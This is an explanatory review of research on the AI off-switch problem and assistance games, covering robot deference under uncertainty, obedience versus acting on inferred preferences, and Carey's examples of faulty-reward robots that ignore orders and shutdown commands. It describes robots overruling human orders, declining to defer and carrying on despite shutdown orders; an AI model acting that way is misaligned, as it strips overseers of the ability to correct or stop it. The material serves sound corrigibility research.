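In all of these models, the robot starts with a belief about U, whereas Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game*, have the robot learn that belief from the human's choices. They object that the 2017 game-theoretic version leaves this learning out, and they find it counterintuitive to describe an irrational human as minimising her own utility. With only two options, this description does not make the calculations wrong, but it does not explain why she errs.

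A signalling game has a sender with private information and a receiver who acts on the sender's message. Here the human is the sender, and her message is a set of choices. In the paper's example, she wants a good risotto and compares recipes that differ only in the amount of butter. The robot uses her comparisons to estimate how much she would like any given amount. It then proposes a new recipe and can use it at once, keep to the best recipe she already knows, or let her choose between the two. Keeping to the old recipe replaces being switched off, but its value is no longer fixed at 0, and the robot may be unsure of that value too.

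When she compares two recipes, she misjudges each by a random, normally distributed amount and picks the one that seems better. She makes these errors in both the message and her final decision. The robot learns with a Gaussian process, a statistical method that gives a probability distribution over the possible utility functions instead of a single best fit. The paper derives a value of deferring that has the same structure as Theorem 2, with the difference in value between the new and old recipes in place of U.

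The main result covers four cases:

| | Robot certain of her utility | Robot uncertain of her utility |
|---|---|---|
| Human never errs | Deferring ties with the best alternative | Deferring is always optimal |
| Human errs at random | Deferring is never optimal | Deferring is optimal only if its expected value is at least that of the best alternative |

When the human can make mistakes, uncertainty is necessary for deference but not sufficient. As in the original game, a robot that is certain has nothing to gain by waiting for someone who may choose wrongly. Even a robot whose estimate is badly wrong will refuse to defer if it treats that estimate as exact.

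The paper concludes from this that designers shouldn't have a robot estimate human utility with a model that gives no measure of its own uncertainty, such as an ordinary neural network. To illustrate, a simulation generated a random utility function and 30 noisy comparisons in each of 1,000 runs, then computed the robot's best move under four methods of learning. One method kept only the single most probable utility function, which the paper treats as equivalent to using a neural network, and that robot never deferred. The other three represented uncertainty with varying accuracy but led to similar decisions, so a rough measure of uncertainty was nearly as good as an accurate one. This second finding is more informative, because the main result already implied that the first robot would never defer.

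Benavoli and colleagues interpret a robot's refusal to defer as disabling its off switch. This reading is broad, because a robot that drops its proposal and keeps to the old recipe hasn't deferred either, yet nobody would need to stop it.

The paper also considers a second kind of limited rationality, in which the human makes no random errors but can't tell two options apart if their values are too close. In that case she names both, and the model applies a small penalty for the imprecise answer. The paper again concludes that the robot must be uncertain if it is to leave the switch alone. That conclusion is stronger than the paper's proposition, under which a robot with no uncertainty has a reason not to defer only when it believes the two options are too close for her to distinguish. If it believes they are far apart, it expects her to choose correctly, so deferring is as good as the best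 alternative.

In this second version, the human and the robot want the same thing, so the human has no reason to mislead the robot. The paper says random errors could still make a misleading message worthwhile in a single round, and it leaves repeated play to later work. It also assumes that the robot's starting beliefs are common knowledge, which it says is unlikely in real applications.

In a follow-up paper, *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025) connect the two kinds of limited rationality. They observe that a person who can't tell two options apart, but has to pick one, will sometimes pick the worse. The same happens when her aims conflict and neither option is better on all of them. If asked again, she may reverse her choice, which looks like irrationality to the robot. Developers commonly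 force such choices when they collect preferences for training language models, by asking people which of two answers is better without letting them say that they can't choose.

In the models above, a robot has less reason to defer to people when it sees them make more mistakes. Questions that force a choice could make people look less reliable than they are, and so make a robot that learns from their answers less willing to let them stop it. The follow-up paper's remedy is to let people say that they can't choose, and to have the robot learn from that answer too.

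## How uncertain a designer should make the robot

In the models so far, the robot's uncertainty about its owner is a given, but a company that builds robots can choose it. A more uncertain robot is more willing to wait for its owner. Near the end of the off-switch paper, though, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues argue against making the robot as uncertain as possible. They think an agent that is too sure of its estimates will be hard to correct, and one that isn't sure enough will be ineffective.

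### The designer's problem

A designer has to program the robot before knowing who will buy it. Market research shows how U, the value of the robot's proposed action, varies from one customer to another. Each customer also gives the robot a noisy signal of her own U, such as a remark about a similar hotel. The robot combines the two using Bayes' rule, and the result is its posterior, the belief it holds after the signal. Suppose that U has mean m and standard deviation τ across customers, that the noise in the signal has standard deviation s, and that both are normal. After a signal y, the robot's belief about U has

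μ = m + w(y − m) and σ² = (1 − w)τ², where w = τ²/(τ² + s²)

The weight w measures how much the robot trusts the signal. The designer can make the robot less certain by programming it to believe that s is larger than it really is. This lowers w and raises σ, though never above τ. It also moves μ back towards the average customer, so the robot becomes more willing to wait for its owner and less responsive to what she told it.

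Hadfield-Menell and colleagues simulated this choice. The average value to customers was highest when the robot's σ matched that of the correct posterior. Raising σ further strengthened the incentive to defer, Δ, but made the robot less useful. In another simulation, the robot chose among several actions, and requiring a given minimum Δ reduced value more when there were more actions.

They take the results as evidence that building systems that allow people to turn them off "is likely to reduce the value these systems can generate". This is too broad, because making an overconfident robot less certain increases both its value and its deference. The two conflict only once σ exceeds the correct level.

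### Where the loss comes from

The correct posterior after a signal describes the customers who would have sent it, so the move that looks best under that posterior is the best one for them on average. A robot with any other belief can do no better on average, and it does worse only if it chooses a different move.

With one possible action, a human who never errs and free questions, extra uncertainty costs nothing, because the robot waits in any case.

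It can cost something if she makes mistakes. Take a noisily rational human with β = 1 and a signal that matches the average customer, so that μ stays at 1 however much weight the robot gives the signal. Acting at once is worth 1. The value of waiting depends on the correct σ:

| Correct σ | Act at once | Wait |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.87 |
| 2 | 1 | 1.21 |
| 4 | 1 | 2.01 |

The robot should wait if σ is above about 1.41, the boundary from the previous section. If the designer sets σ to 2 when the correct value is 1, the robot waits when it should act, and the customer loses 0.13 on average. If the designer sets σ to 1 when the correct value is 2, the robot acts when it should wait, and she loses 0.21. Setting σ to 3 when the correct value is 2 is harmless, because the robot waits in either case.

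Waiting needlessly loses at most half of μ, which is 0.5 here, because a noisily rational human does at least as well as a coin toss, and a coin toss would preserve half of μ on average. The loss from acting needlessly has no such limit, and is 1.01 when the correct σ is 4. So a designer who has only one action to consider, and who can't tell which error is more likely, has some reason to make the robot too uncertain rather than too confident.

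This advice is less safe when the robot has to choose what to propose. Suppose a booking assistant can suggest one of two hotels to a customer who never errs. The first is worth 2 to the average customer and the second 0, and individual values vary around those averages with a standard deviation of 4. This customer's remarks suggest that the first is worth 0 to her and the second 6. The noise in her remarks also has a standard deviation of 4, so the correct weight on her remarks is one half. If the designer overstates that standard deviation as 12, the weight falls to one tenth.

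| | Correct noise | Exaggerated noise |
|---|---|---|
| Estimated value of the first hotel | 1 | 1.8 |
| Estimated value of the second hotel | 3 | 0.6 |
| Hotel that the assistant proposes | Second | First |
| Assistant's σ | 2.8 | 3.8 |
| Incentive to defer (Δ) | 0.21 | 0.78 |
| Expected value to the customer | 3.21 | 1.70 |

The less certain assistant has almost four times the incentive to wait for her answer, but is worth only about half as much to her. Although she can refuse a hotel she would dislike, she misses out on any she would have liked that the assistant never mentions.

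Ignoring the customer's remarks can lose more value when there are more options. Suppose that every hotel is worth 0 to the average customer, with the same spread and noise as before. An assistant that ignores her remarks has to pick a hotel at random. Because she can refuse its choice, the assistant is worth 1.60 to her on average, however many hotels there are. An assistant that gives her remarks the correct weight is also worth 1.60 with one hotel, but 2.39 with two, 3.58 with five and 4.49 with ten.

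In this second example, the customer loses something only if the assistant ignores her remarks completely. If it gives them a little weight, it still ranks the hotels in the right order, because it discounts all her remarks equally. Partial distrust matters when some options are more popular than others, as in the first example, because it makes the robot favour what most people want over what this customer wants.

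### Calibration as a target

A designer should therefore aim for a calibrated robot, one whose stated probabilities match how often things happen. If it gives each of 100 actions a 70% chance of being welcome, about 70 of them should be welcome. A useful robot's confidence also has to discriminate, meaning that it is higher when the robot is right than when it is wrong. The assistant that ignores every remark and treats each customer as a random draw from the population is perfectly calibrated, but it can't tell which customers will like a hotel, only how many.

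In the simulations, the designer also knows the true spread of customers' preferences and the true amount of noise. A real designer has to estimate both, so Neth's worry about a robot's initial beliefs applies here too.

### An assistant that builds houses

A robot has a much harder time keeping a calibrated belief when it can't list all the goals a person might have. Laidlaw and colleagues tested whether an uncertain assistant can be useful in this setting, using a simplified version of Minecraft, a video game in which players place and break blocks. Earlier assistance games had fewer than 20 possible goals, but this one has more than 10^400. The human can see the house she is supposed to build, but the assistant can't. When either player places or breaks a block, both gain a point if the change brings the structure closer to the goal and lose a point if the change takes the structure further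 away.

Laidlaw and colleagues first tried PPO, a standard reinforcement-learning method that adjusts an agent's behaviour directly from the rewards it receives. Working with a simulated human, the basic version of this assistant built none of the house, and the best of several modified versions built about 7% of it. The researchers think the reward was too noisy to learn from. The clearest pattern early in training was that placing blocks usually loses points, so the assistant learned to build little or nothing.

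One of the modifications rewarded the assistant only for its own moves. The paper warns that this could be dangerous, because the assistant might gain by stopping the human from building so that it could do the work itself. The assistant has a reason to help her build only if it shares her reward.

The paper's own method, AssistanceZero, separates predicting the goal from choosing what to do. It extends AlphaZero, a program that learned chess and Go by playing against itself. A neural network estimates the probability of each type of block at each position in the finished house and predicts the human's next move. A search procedure then simulates sequences of moves and favours those that do well on average across the predictions. Training penalises the network for giving a low probability to the blocks that turn out to belong in the house. On average this penalty is lowest when the probabilities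 are accurate, so the method trains the assistant towards the correct posterior.

With the same simulated human, AssistanceZero built 27% of the house, and the human needed 158 moves to place and break blocks instead of 200. Laidlaw and colleagues also compared it with two assistants that learned by imitation. One predicted a human builder's next action, much as code autocomplete does for programmers. The other started from the first and then learned to copy an expert human assistant, similar to an early stage of chatbot training. With a more realistic simulated human, these assistants built 2% to 3% of the house, while AssistanceZero built 26%.

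In a study with real people, each participant built the same house five times. After a practice round, they built it alone and with each of three assistants, in random order. For helpfulness, they rated the assistant that had learned from the expert 1.7 out of 5, AssistanceZero 3.1 and an expert human 4.0. They also needed significantly fewer moves with AssistanceZero than alone.

Participants were impressed by how AssistanceZero handled corrections. If it had misplaced several blocks and the human broke one or two of them, it often inferred the mistake and broke the rest. The off-switch game relies on the same reasoning in a shorter task. But the human had no off switch here, and a misplaced block lowers the score by one point and is easy to remove. The test houses also came from the same collection as the training houses, so the assistant's starting beliefs suited the test. Laidlaw and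 colleagues did not make the assistant more or less uncertain than its training left it, so their results show that an uncertain assistant can be useful but do not measure the designer's trade-off.

### When language models ask

Assistants built on language models face a similar choice when a request is ambiguous, since they can act on their best guess or ask what the person meant. Several studies from 2026 measured which they do. These studies can show whether a model is more uncertain, and more likely to ask, when it is about to make a mistake. They do not test whether it accepts shutdown. An assistant that asks which file to delete is gathering information for its own next decision, whereas a robot that defers in the off-switch game lets the human decide. A model could therefore accept or resist shutdown regardless of how often it asks questions.

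The largest dataset comes from Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), which covers 500,000 sessions with Claude Code, the company's programming assistant. Claude Code asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. Anthropic takes this as a sign of some calibration but warns that Claude may not stop at the right moments and may ask unnecessary questions. Harder tasks also leave more to ask about, and there is no record of which guesses would have been wrong, so the data can't show whether Claude is using good judgement or just habitually asks about complicated things. Anthropic also trains Claude to ask about ambiguous tasks, so it may be asking without weighing expected value.

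Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley (2026), in *Referential Uncertainty in Human-AI Collaboration*, had a record of a model's mistakes. In their task, a person who can see a finished puzzle tells the model which pieces to place. The model can't see the finished puzzle and chooses from 24 pieces, many of which look alike. The researchers also had the model say separately how likely each piece was to be the one the person meant.

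For GPT-4.1, these stated beliefs were close to calibrated overall. On average, the model stated a 55% probability that a piece it placed was correct, and 53% of them were. By contrast, the probabilities it assigned internally to its chosen moves averaged 97%. But its stated confidence was a poor guide to which placements were correct. Given one correct and one wrong placement, the model stated higher confidence in the correct one about 65% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

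The results also depended on why an instruction was hard to follow. When Poelitz and colleagues made the instructions vaguer, errors rose from 0% to 77%, and the models' stated uncertainty rose too. When they kept the instructions the same but added similar-looking pieces, errors rose from 19% to 50%, but stated uncertainty barely changed. The model often chose a wrong piece with almost as much confidence as it would have had in the right one, instead of dividing its confidence among the similar pieces. In the off-switch game's terms, σ was too small in the cases where asking would have helped most.

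The models seldom asked for clarification. With the puzzle shown as an image, GPT-4.1 asked on 3.5% of instructions, GPT-5.5 on 6.2% and GPT-5 on 16.7%. GPT-5's questions were at least somewhat well targeted, since it asked about twice as often on instructions that the assistant in the original recordings had got wrong.

A question also has to be useful. In *Reference Games as a Testbed for the Alignment of Model Uncertainty*, Ali, Sieker and colleagues (2026) gave models a person's description of one of three colour grids and told them to ask if they were unsure which grid was meant. GPT-5-mini asked about 13% of the items. Without the option to ask, it had got 71% of those items right, compared with 91% of all items, so it tended to ask about the difficult ones. Qwen2.5-VL-72B, an open model, asked about 24% of the items, but it did not consistently ask more often about the harder ones.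 Only 42% of its questions were relevant to the task, and it became slightly less accurate on those items after a person had answered.

A designer can make a model ask more often by setting a threshold for its uncertainty. In a prompt from *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026), an agent scores its uncertainty about a request from 0 to 1 and must ask for clarification if the score reaches the designer's threshold. This works well only if the score distinguishes cases where the model is wrong from cases where it is right. Poelitz and colleagues calculated that if their models flagged every placement with above-median uncertainty, they would catch between 57% and 68% of the wrong placements but also flag between 41% and 48% of the correct ones. Lowering the threshold would catch more mistakes but also cause more false alarms.

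*Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) bases the decision whether to ask a question on the assistance game instead. Its assistant, REVOIR, uses a language model to list several things the user might want and to weigh how well each fits the conversation. It simulates the answers to a possible question and estimates how much they would improve its next action. It asks only if the improvement outweighs the drawbacks of asking.

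In cooking tasks, REVOIR assisted a simulated user who had hidden preferences, such as for non-dairy milk. With examples of other users' preferences, it satisfied 56% to 59% of the hidden preferences, about 6 percentage points more than an assistant that always asked. Without the examples, it roughly matched that assistant while asking about an eleventh as many questions. In a separate test on ambiguous questions, Nguyen-Hien and colleagues found that ordinary reasoning models asked very little when set to reason for longer, apparently because they spent the extra effort composing a better answer. All of the users in these tests were simulated, and simulated users may be easier to predict than people.

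Poelitz and colleagues also examined how well people can judge a model's proposals. They showed 210 people recordings of the puzzle task and asked how they would respond to each placement. People who saw only the model's usual messages would have accepted 78% of the wrong placements, and their ratings of how likely each placement was to be correct did not distinguish right placements from wrong ones. A robot has little reason to defer to someone who cannot tell whether its proposals are right.

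People did better when the messages described the chosen piece precisely and expressed doubt about some of the wrong placements. They accepted 36% of the wrong placements and 74% of the correct ones. However, the researchers had used the correct answers to decide where to add doubt. When they instead added it wherever the model's stated uncertainty was high, people became more doubtful in general but no better at spotting mistakes.

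## Obeying orders or acting on inferred preferences

In the off-switch game, the human waits for the robot to propose an action. People often give a machine orders instead, and it has to decide how literally to take them. *Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) studies a robot that can either follow an order or do what it thinks the person really wants. A self-driving car, for example, should let its owner take over when it is going too fast in the snow, but not a child who switches it to manual driving by accident.

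### Orders as evidence

The model runs over many rounds. In each round the robot can choose among several actions, and each action a has a list of features φ(a), which are properties that the human might care about. The reward is a weighted sum of the features:

R(a) = θ₁φ₁(a) + θ₂φ₂(a) + …

Only the human knows the weights θ, which never change. She orders one of the actions. The robot uses the order to update its estimate of θ, then chooses an action, which may differ from the one she ordered. Inferring a person's reward function from her behaviour is called inverse reinforcement learning. The human is noisily rational, so the probability that she orders action a is proportional to exp(R(a)/β). With only two actions, this is the earlier formula with U as the difference between their rewards.

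The theorems assume that nothing the robot does in one round affects the options in the next. It therefore never has to give up reward now in order to learn something for later. Milli and colleagues compare robots on two measures:

- obedience, the probability that the robot follows the human's order;
- the autonomy advantage, the average reward of the robot's action minus the average reward of the action she ordered.

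A blindly obedient robot has an obedience of 1 and an autonomy advantage of 0. A robot has to disobey some of its owner's orders to do better than it would by following them all.

A robot that acts on inferred preferences keeps the final choice, unlike a robot that waits in the off-switch game. It would treat an order to shut down as evidence, which it could overrule. A large autonomy advantage is good for the owner, but it doesn't show that the robot accepts correction.

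### Two hotels

Suppose a booking assistant tracks two features, how quiet a hotel is and how central. On every trip it can book a quiet hotel with features (1, 0) or a central one with features (0, 1). 80% of its customers have weights (1, 3), so the quiet hotel is worth 1 to them and the central one 3. The other 20% have weights (3, 1). All customers have a β of 2, so they order the wrong hotel 27% of the time.

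A new customer orders the quiet hotel. She could be one of the minority who ordered correctly (0.2 × 0.73 = 0.15) or one of the majority who made a mistake (0.8 × 0.27 = 0.22). The chance that she really prefers quiet is therefore only about 40%. Averaged over both possibilities, her weights are (1.8, 2.2), so the assistant books the central hotel against her order. It would also have booked the central hotel if she had asked for it, so every new customer gets the same hotel:

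| Customer | Share | Value if the assistant obeys | Value if it acts on its estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prefers central | 80% | 2.46 | 3.00 |
| Prefers quiet | 20% | 2.46 | 1.00 |
| Average | | 2.46 | 2.60 |

On the first trip, the assistant obeys 64% of orders and has an average autonomy advantage of 0.14. But one customer in five loses 1.46, because the assistant treats their order as a probable slip when most people want something else.

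### What the optimal robot does

The assistant chooses the action that is best under the posterior mean of θ, the average of the possible weights given everything it has heard. This maximizes expected reward because the reward is linear in the weights, so an action's expected reward equals its reward under the average weights.

The paper's first theorem says that a robot that picks the best policy does at least as well on average as a blindly obedient one. This is because blind obedience is one of the policies it can pick. Free information can't make a decision-maker worse off on average for the same reason, since ignoring it is always an option. The argument requires the robot's prior and its model of the human to be correct.

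Milli and colleagues then show that the optimal robot is blindly obedient if and only if the human is rational. If she never errs, the robot can use each order to rule out all the weights under which that order would have been a mistake. Her latest order is the best action under all the remaining weights, and so under their average too. If she does err, the robot's estimate approaches the true weights as orders accumulate, and a robot that knows the weights can tell when an order isn't the best action.

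The second half of this argument works only if the robot can learn about her preferences from her orders. If she chose at random, it would learn nothing, and a robot with no initial idea of her weights (a posterior mean of 0) would do as well by obeying her as by doing anything else, even though she is far from rational. The gain may also take time to appear. If the customers in the hotel example had a β of 1, the assistant would follow every first order, and its autonomy advantage on that trip would be 0.

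Another theorem shows that any robot whose estimate converges to the true weights will eventually follow only the optimal orders. Its autonomy advantage approaches a maximum equal to the average reward that the human's mistakes would have lost. Once the hotel assistant has learned what a customer prefers, it follows the 73% of her orders that are correct and overrules the rest, which gives it an autonomy advantage of 0.54. Customers who prefer quiet, who lost out on the first trip, now gain as much as everyone else.

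Obedience and autonomy advantage can rise together. As the hotel assistant learns, it stops overruling correct orders, so its obedience rises from 64% to 73% and its autonomy advantage from 0.14 to 0.54. Milli and colleagues describe the two as a trade-off, which is right in the sense that a fully obedient robot can't have any autonomy advantage.

All the disobedience in this model comes from the human's mistakes in choosing. *The Intelligent Disobedience Game* (Hornig, 2026) models an assistant that overrides an instruction to prevent harm, in a game where the human and the assistant have different information. One problem Hornig identifies is a "safety trap", in which the assistant keeps avoiding harm but never achieves what the human wanted.

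### More to gain, but slower learning

An owner who makes more mistakes leaves the robot more to gain in the long run, but each of her orders is weaker evidence of what she wants. In the hotel example, the assistant starts to book the quiet hotel once a customer's orders for it outnumber her orders for the central one by enough to outweigh the prior. Both the required margin and the time it takes to build up grow with β:

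| β | Share of orders that are mistakes | Autonomy advantage in the long run | Average number of trips until the assistant first books the quiet hotel for someone who prefers it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12% | 0.24 | 1.3 |
| 2 | 27% | 0.54 | 4.3 |
| 5 | 40% | 0.80 | 20 |

Milli and colleagues found the same pattern in simulations with β set to 1, 2, 5 and 10. The autonomy advantage converged to a higher value, but more slowly, when the human was more error-prone.

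Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021) proved in *Human irrationality* that a noisily rational human can reveal far more about her reward than a perfectly rational one, provided that the robot models her errors correctly. In the hotel example, a customer who never errs orders the quiet hotel every time, whether she slightly prefers it or can't sleep anywhere else. If she errs at random, the robot can infer the strength of her preference from how often she orders the central hotel.

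### The maximum-likelihood robot

Calculating a posterior mean can take too much computation in a complex environment. The robot can instead use the maximum-likelihood estimate, which takes less computation and consists of the weights that make the human's orders most probable. This method uses no prior, so the robot never discounts an order on the grounds that most people want something else.

As a result, it follows any first order that some set of weights could justify. Suppose that the human's first order is the best action under some weights. Doubling all the weights leaves it the best action and makes her more likely to order it, because she makes fewer mistakes when more is at stake. If the weights keep growing, the probability of her order approaches 1. Under any weights that make a different action better, the probability of her order is below one half, since she would have been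 more likely to order the better action. The most likely weights must therefore be ones under which her order is the best action, so the robot obeys. (Strictly, no maximum exists, because larger weights always fit a single order better. Milli and colleagues deal with this by capping the size of the weights at some very large number.)

A robot that acts on an estimate of the weights can't follow an order that no weights justify. So if any such robot would follow the first order, the maximum-likelihood robot follows it too. The posterior-mean robot may not, as in the example of the customer who asked for the quiet hotel. Milli and colleagues see this difference as a reason to prefer the maximum-likelihood robot early on, when it gives people "the benefit of the doubt".

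Some orders call for an action that is not the single best choice under any weights. In the paper's example, three actions have the features (−1, −1), (0, 0) and (1, 1). The third action is best if the weights add up to a positive number, and the first is best if they add up to a negative number. The second can at most tie with the others. A robot that tracks only these two features therefore treats an order for the second action as a mistake, even on the first round.

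The argument about first orders extends to later ones. As long as some set of weights makes all the orders so far optimal, the maximum-likelihood robot obeys the latest. It disobeys only when the orders conflict, which three trips with two features are enough to show:

1. Two hotels are equally central, and one is quieter by 1 point. The customer orders the quieter one.
2. Two hotels are equally quiet, and one is more central by 1 point. She orders the more central one.
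3. One hotel is better than the other by half a point on both features. She orders the other one.

On its own, the third order would make sense for someone who dislikes both quiet and central hotels. But the first order implies a positive weight on quiet and the second a positive weight on centrality, so at least one of the three must be a mistake. Let q and c be the two weights divided by β, and let s(x) = 1/(1 + exp(−x)). The probability of all three orders is

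s(q) × s(c) × s(−(q + c)/2)

The expression is symmetric in q and c, so they are equal at the maximum. Increasing q raises the logarithm of the first factor at the rate 1 − s(q) and lowers the logarithm of the third at the rate s(q)/2. The two rates are equal when s(q) = 2/3, which gives q = c = ln 2, or about 0.69. Both estimated weights are positive, so the robot disobeys the third order and books the better hotel.

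### Why a wrong β does not change its actions

The calculation gave the weights divided by β, because the likelihood of any set of orders depends only on this ratio. The robot didn't need to know β itself to find the best hotel. If it assumes a β of 1, it estimates both weights as 0.69, and if it assumes a β of 10, it estimates both as 6.9. The best hotel is the same in either case, because multiplying every weight by the same positive number doesn't change the ranking of the actions. Milli and colleagues suggest that this may help explain why a popular method, maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning, works well in practice. In their model, this method is equivalent to maximum-likelihood estimation with β fixed at 1.

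The posterior-mean robot lacks this protection because its prior already includes assumptions about the size of the weights. In the first hotel example, the assistant obeys an initial order for the quiet hotel if it assumes a β below 1.44 and disobeys if it assumes a higher β. If the true β is 2 but the assistant assumes 1, it takes the order too seriously and obeys it.

Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2022), in *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*, measured this problem for robots that use the posterior mean. Their simulated humans gave demonstrations, compared pairs of routes, or stopped the robot partway along a route. When the human was very error-prone, a robot with a default β learned much less well than one that had first estimated β from a few tasks with known rewards. Overestimating the human's reliability harmed learning more than underestimating it,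 because it made the robot overconfident about what her mistakes meant. Ghosal and colleagues therefore advise designers who can't estimate her reliability to err on the low side. That is sensible for learning, but it can make a robot less obedient, as with the hotel assistant, which overrules the customer precisely when it assumes that she is unreliable.

The maximum-likelihood robot is robust only in its ranking of actions. If it assumes a β ten times too large, it overestimates the stakes by a factor of ten, which matters when it must compare them with something fixed, such as the price of a phone call to ask. Like the robot that never deferred in the simulation by Benavoli and colleagues, it also has no measure of its own uncertainty. It follows a first order because the order determines its estimate, but once it has made the estimate, it has no reason to wait for anyone.

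Its robustness also depends on one β describing all of the human's choices. Suppose a customer has a β of 1 when she compares hotels for quiet but 4 when she compares locations, because she reads maps badly. The robot can't distinguish her frequent mistakes about location from a lack of interest in it, so it estimates the weight she gives location, relative to quiet, at a quarter of its true value.

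Systematic biases can cause larger errors. Chan and colleagues simulated people who were short-sighted, too optimistic or otherwise predictably irrational. A robot that treated these biases as random noise sometimes did worse than one that ignored the people's behaviour and kept its prior beliefs about their preferences.

The rounds in this model are independent. When actions have lasting effects, the robot also needs to know how much the human discounts later rewards and how she expects the world to respond. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024) confirms that the noisily rational model tolerates any error in β, but proves that even a tiny error about the discount factor or the environment removes the guarantee that the inferred reward is close to the true one. This is a worst-case result, so such an error may do little harm in a typical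 task.

### Extra and missing features

Milli and colleagues ran their main simulations with 10 actions, 10 features and a β of 2. They drew new weights for each human and new features for every action in each round, all from standard normal distributions. The robot used the maximum-likelihood estimate. At first it obeyed nearly every order. Over 100 rounds, its obedience fell towards the share of orders that were optimal, and its autonomy advantage rose towards the maximum.

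In the next experiment, the robot tracked between 1 and 20 features, while the human always cared about 10. Extra features made the robot more obedient than it would have been with the right ones. Its autonomy advantage stayed positive and converged to the maximum, because the robot could learn that the irrelevant features had no weight. When features were missing, the robot was less obedient than it should have been, and its autonomy advantage could be negative, in which case its owner would have been better off with a blindly obedient robot.

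The third trip in the hotel example shows why. Suppose the hotel the customer ordered takes dogs and the better-placed one doesn't. If the robot also tracks whether hotels take dogs, all three of her orders make sense together, and it obeys. A robot that tracks only quiet and centrality has to treat one of her orders as a mistake, so it overrules a good request. If she has no dog and did make a mistake, the robot with the extra feature obeys an order it should have ignored, but further orders will correct its estimate. The other robot can't learn about a feature it doesn't track, however many orders she gives.

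How often the robot obeys a first order depends on how many of the ten actions could be best under some weights. If the robot tracks one feature, only the actions with the highest and lowest scores on that feature qualify, so it can obey a first order only for those two. With nine or more features and random scores, every action is best under some weights, and the robot obeys every first order.

By a rough calculation, the best of the ten actions in this set-up is worth about 4.7 on average, and the actions the human orders are worth a little over 3. A robot that tracks just one relevant feature averages about 1.2, even if it has learned that feature's weight exactly. It has to track around half of the features to do as well as a robot that always obeys.

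Milli and colleagues conclude that designers should give a robot too many features rather than too few. In the long run they want robots that decide intelligently when to obey, but they think robots should err on the side of obedience while their models of people are still imperfect.

### Detecting missing features from the first ten orders

If the maximum-likelihood robot has the right features, it should agree with almost any first order. Milli and colleagues turn this into a test. The robot begins with a burn-in period, which in the simulations lasts for ten rounds, and obeys every order during it. For each of those orders, the robot also works out what it would have done if that had been the first order it ever received. It then calculates how often this matches the order. If the share is close to 1, the robot starts to act on its estimate of the weights. If the share falls below a threshold,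 the robot concludes that it is probably missing features and obeys every order from then on. (The paper gives the condition for a share close to 1 as "undominated" orders being rare, but it must mean dominated ones, which no weights can justify.)

In the simulations, this robot had a higher autonomy advantage than the ordinary maximum-likelihood robot when features were missing, and performed equally well when none were missing. The burn-in period doesn't reduce long-run performance, since ten rounds of obedience don't affect where the estimate ends up. The test depends on the maximum-likelihood estimate, however. A posterior-mean robot might reject a first order because of its prior, so its disagreement would not be clear evidence of a missing feature.

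The test can detect a missing feature only when the robot receives an order that its remaining features cannot justify. With ten actions and nine of the ten features, every order has a justification, so the robot always passes. The undetected gap does little harm in the simulations, where no feature matters more than the others on average and nine of them are enough to earn about 4.5 out of a possible 4.7. It could matter a lot if the missing feature were the one the owner cared about most.

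The problem is worse when the robot has fewer options. If it can choose between only two actions, such as carrying on and shutting down, then whichever one the human orders, some set of weights justifies that order, as long as the actions differ in at least one feature the robot tracks. The robot then passes the test no matter how many features it is missing. Carey (2017) points out in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* that the robot can also pass if it fails to distinguish a good action from a bad one.

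Later methods check for missing features continuously instead of in a single test at the start. *Learning under Misspecified Objective Spaces* (2018) describes a robot that estimates how well its features explain each physical correction a person makes, and learns less from corrections its features explain badly. This reduced unintended learning when a correction concerned something outside the robot's model, and preserved performance when it didn't. But the robot still can't identify what it is missing. *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (2020) uses a robot arm to apply the same idea to both demonstrations and corrections.

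The robot in *Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026) looks for features that people's demonstrations have neglected. If a feature barely varies between demonstrations, the robot infers that people were controlling it deliberately. If a feature varies widely, the robot says it is unsure about that feature and asks for a demonstration that addresses it. The robot recovered the true reward better with these targeted requests than with random ones. The method finds gaps in what people have demonstrated about the features the robot tracks, so a robot with no feature for dogs would not discover that a customer has a dog.

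## Robots with a wrong model of what people want or how they err

A robot that tracks too few features misreads some of its owner's orders. A mistake in its reward function can be worse, because the robot can then ignore every order even while it is unsure what its owner wants. Carey shows this in a series of small games. In each, the robot has a 10% chance of starting with a faulty reward function and doesn't know that a fault is possible.

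### A sign error

What the human wants depends on a parameter θ, which is 0 or 1 with equal probability. She knows θ, but the robot doesn't. A safe plan is worth 1 to her either way. A risky plan is worth 2 if θ is 0 and −50 if θ is 1. She orders one of the plans, and the robot then makes its own choice. It assumes that she orders the best plan at least 99% of the time and otherwise picks at random.

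A robot with the correct reward function follows her order because it can infer θ from that order with near certainty. The faulty robot's reward function has a plus sign where the minus should be, so it values the risky plan at 2 + 52θ, which is either 2 or 54. Both are better than 1, so it carries out the risky plan whatever she orders.

The faulty robot is just as unsure of θ as the sound one, but its uncertainty doesn't affect its choice. Like the robot that believed an action was worth somewhere between 1 and 100, it has nothing to gain by asking. It also learns nothing about θ from her order. Since it thinks the risky plan is best for both values of θ, it can only attribute an order for the safe plan to chance.

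The fault does no harm when θ is 0. In 5% of games, the robot is faulty and θ is 1, and the loss of 50 in these games lowers the average by 2.5. No outcome is worth more than 2, so the other 95% of games cannot make up for this. With the best possible orders, the game is worth −1.05 to the human. If the robot were never faulty, the game would be worth 1.5.

Carey then adds a point partway through the risky plan where the human can order the robot to shut down, which is worth 0. This doesn't help while the robot decides for itself whether to obey, since the faulty robot still expects at least 2 from carrying on. It does help if the designers hard-code the robot to shut down on command. The human can then order the safe plan first and a shutdown second. A sound robot carries out the safe plan, which is worth 1 to her, and a faulty one starts the risky plan and has to stop, which is worth 0.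 The expected value is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.9. (If she instead orders the risky plan whenever θ is 0, she can raise this to 1.45.)

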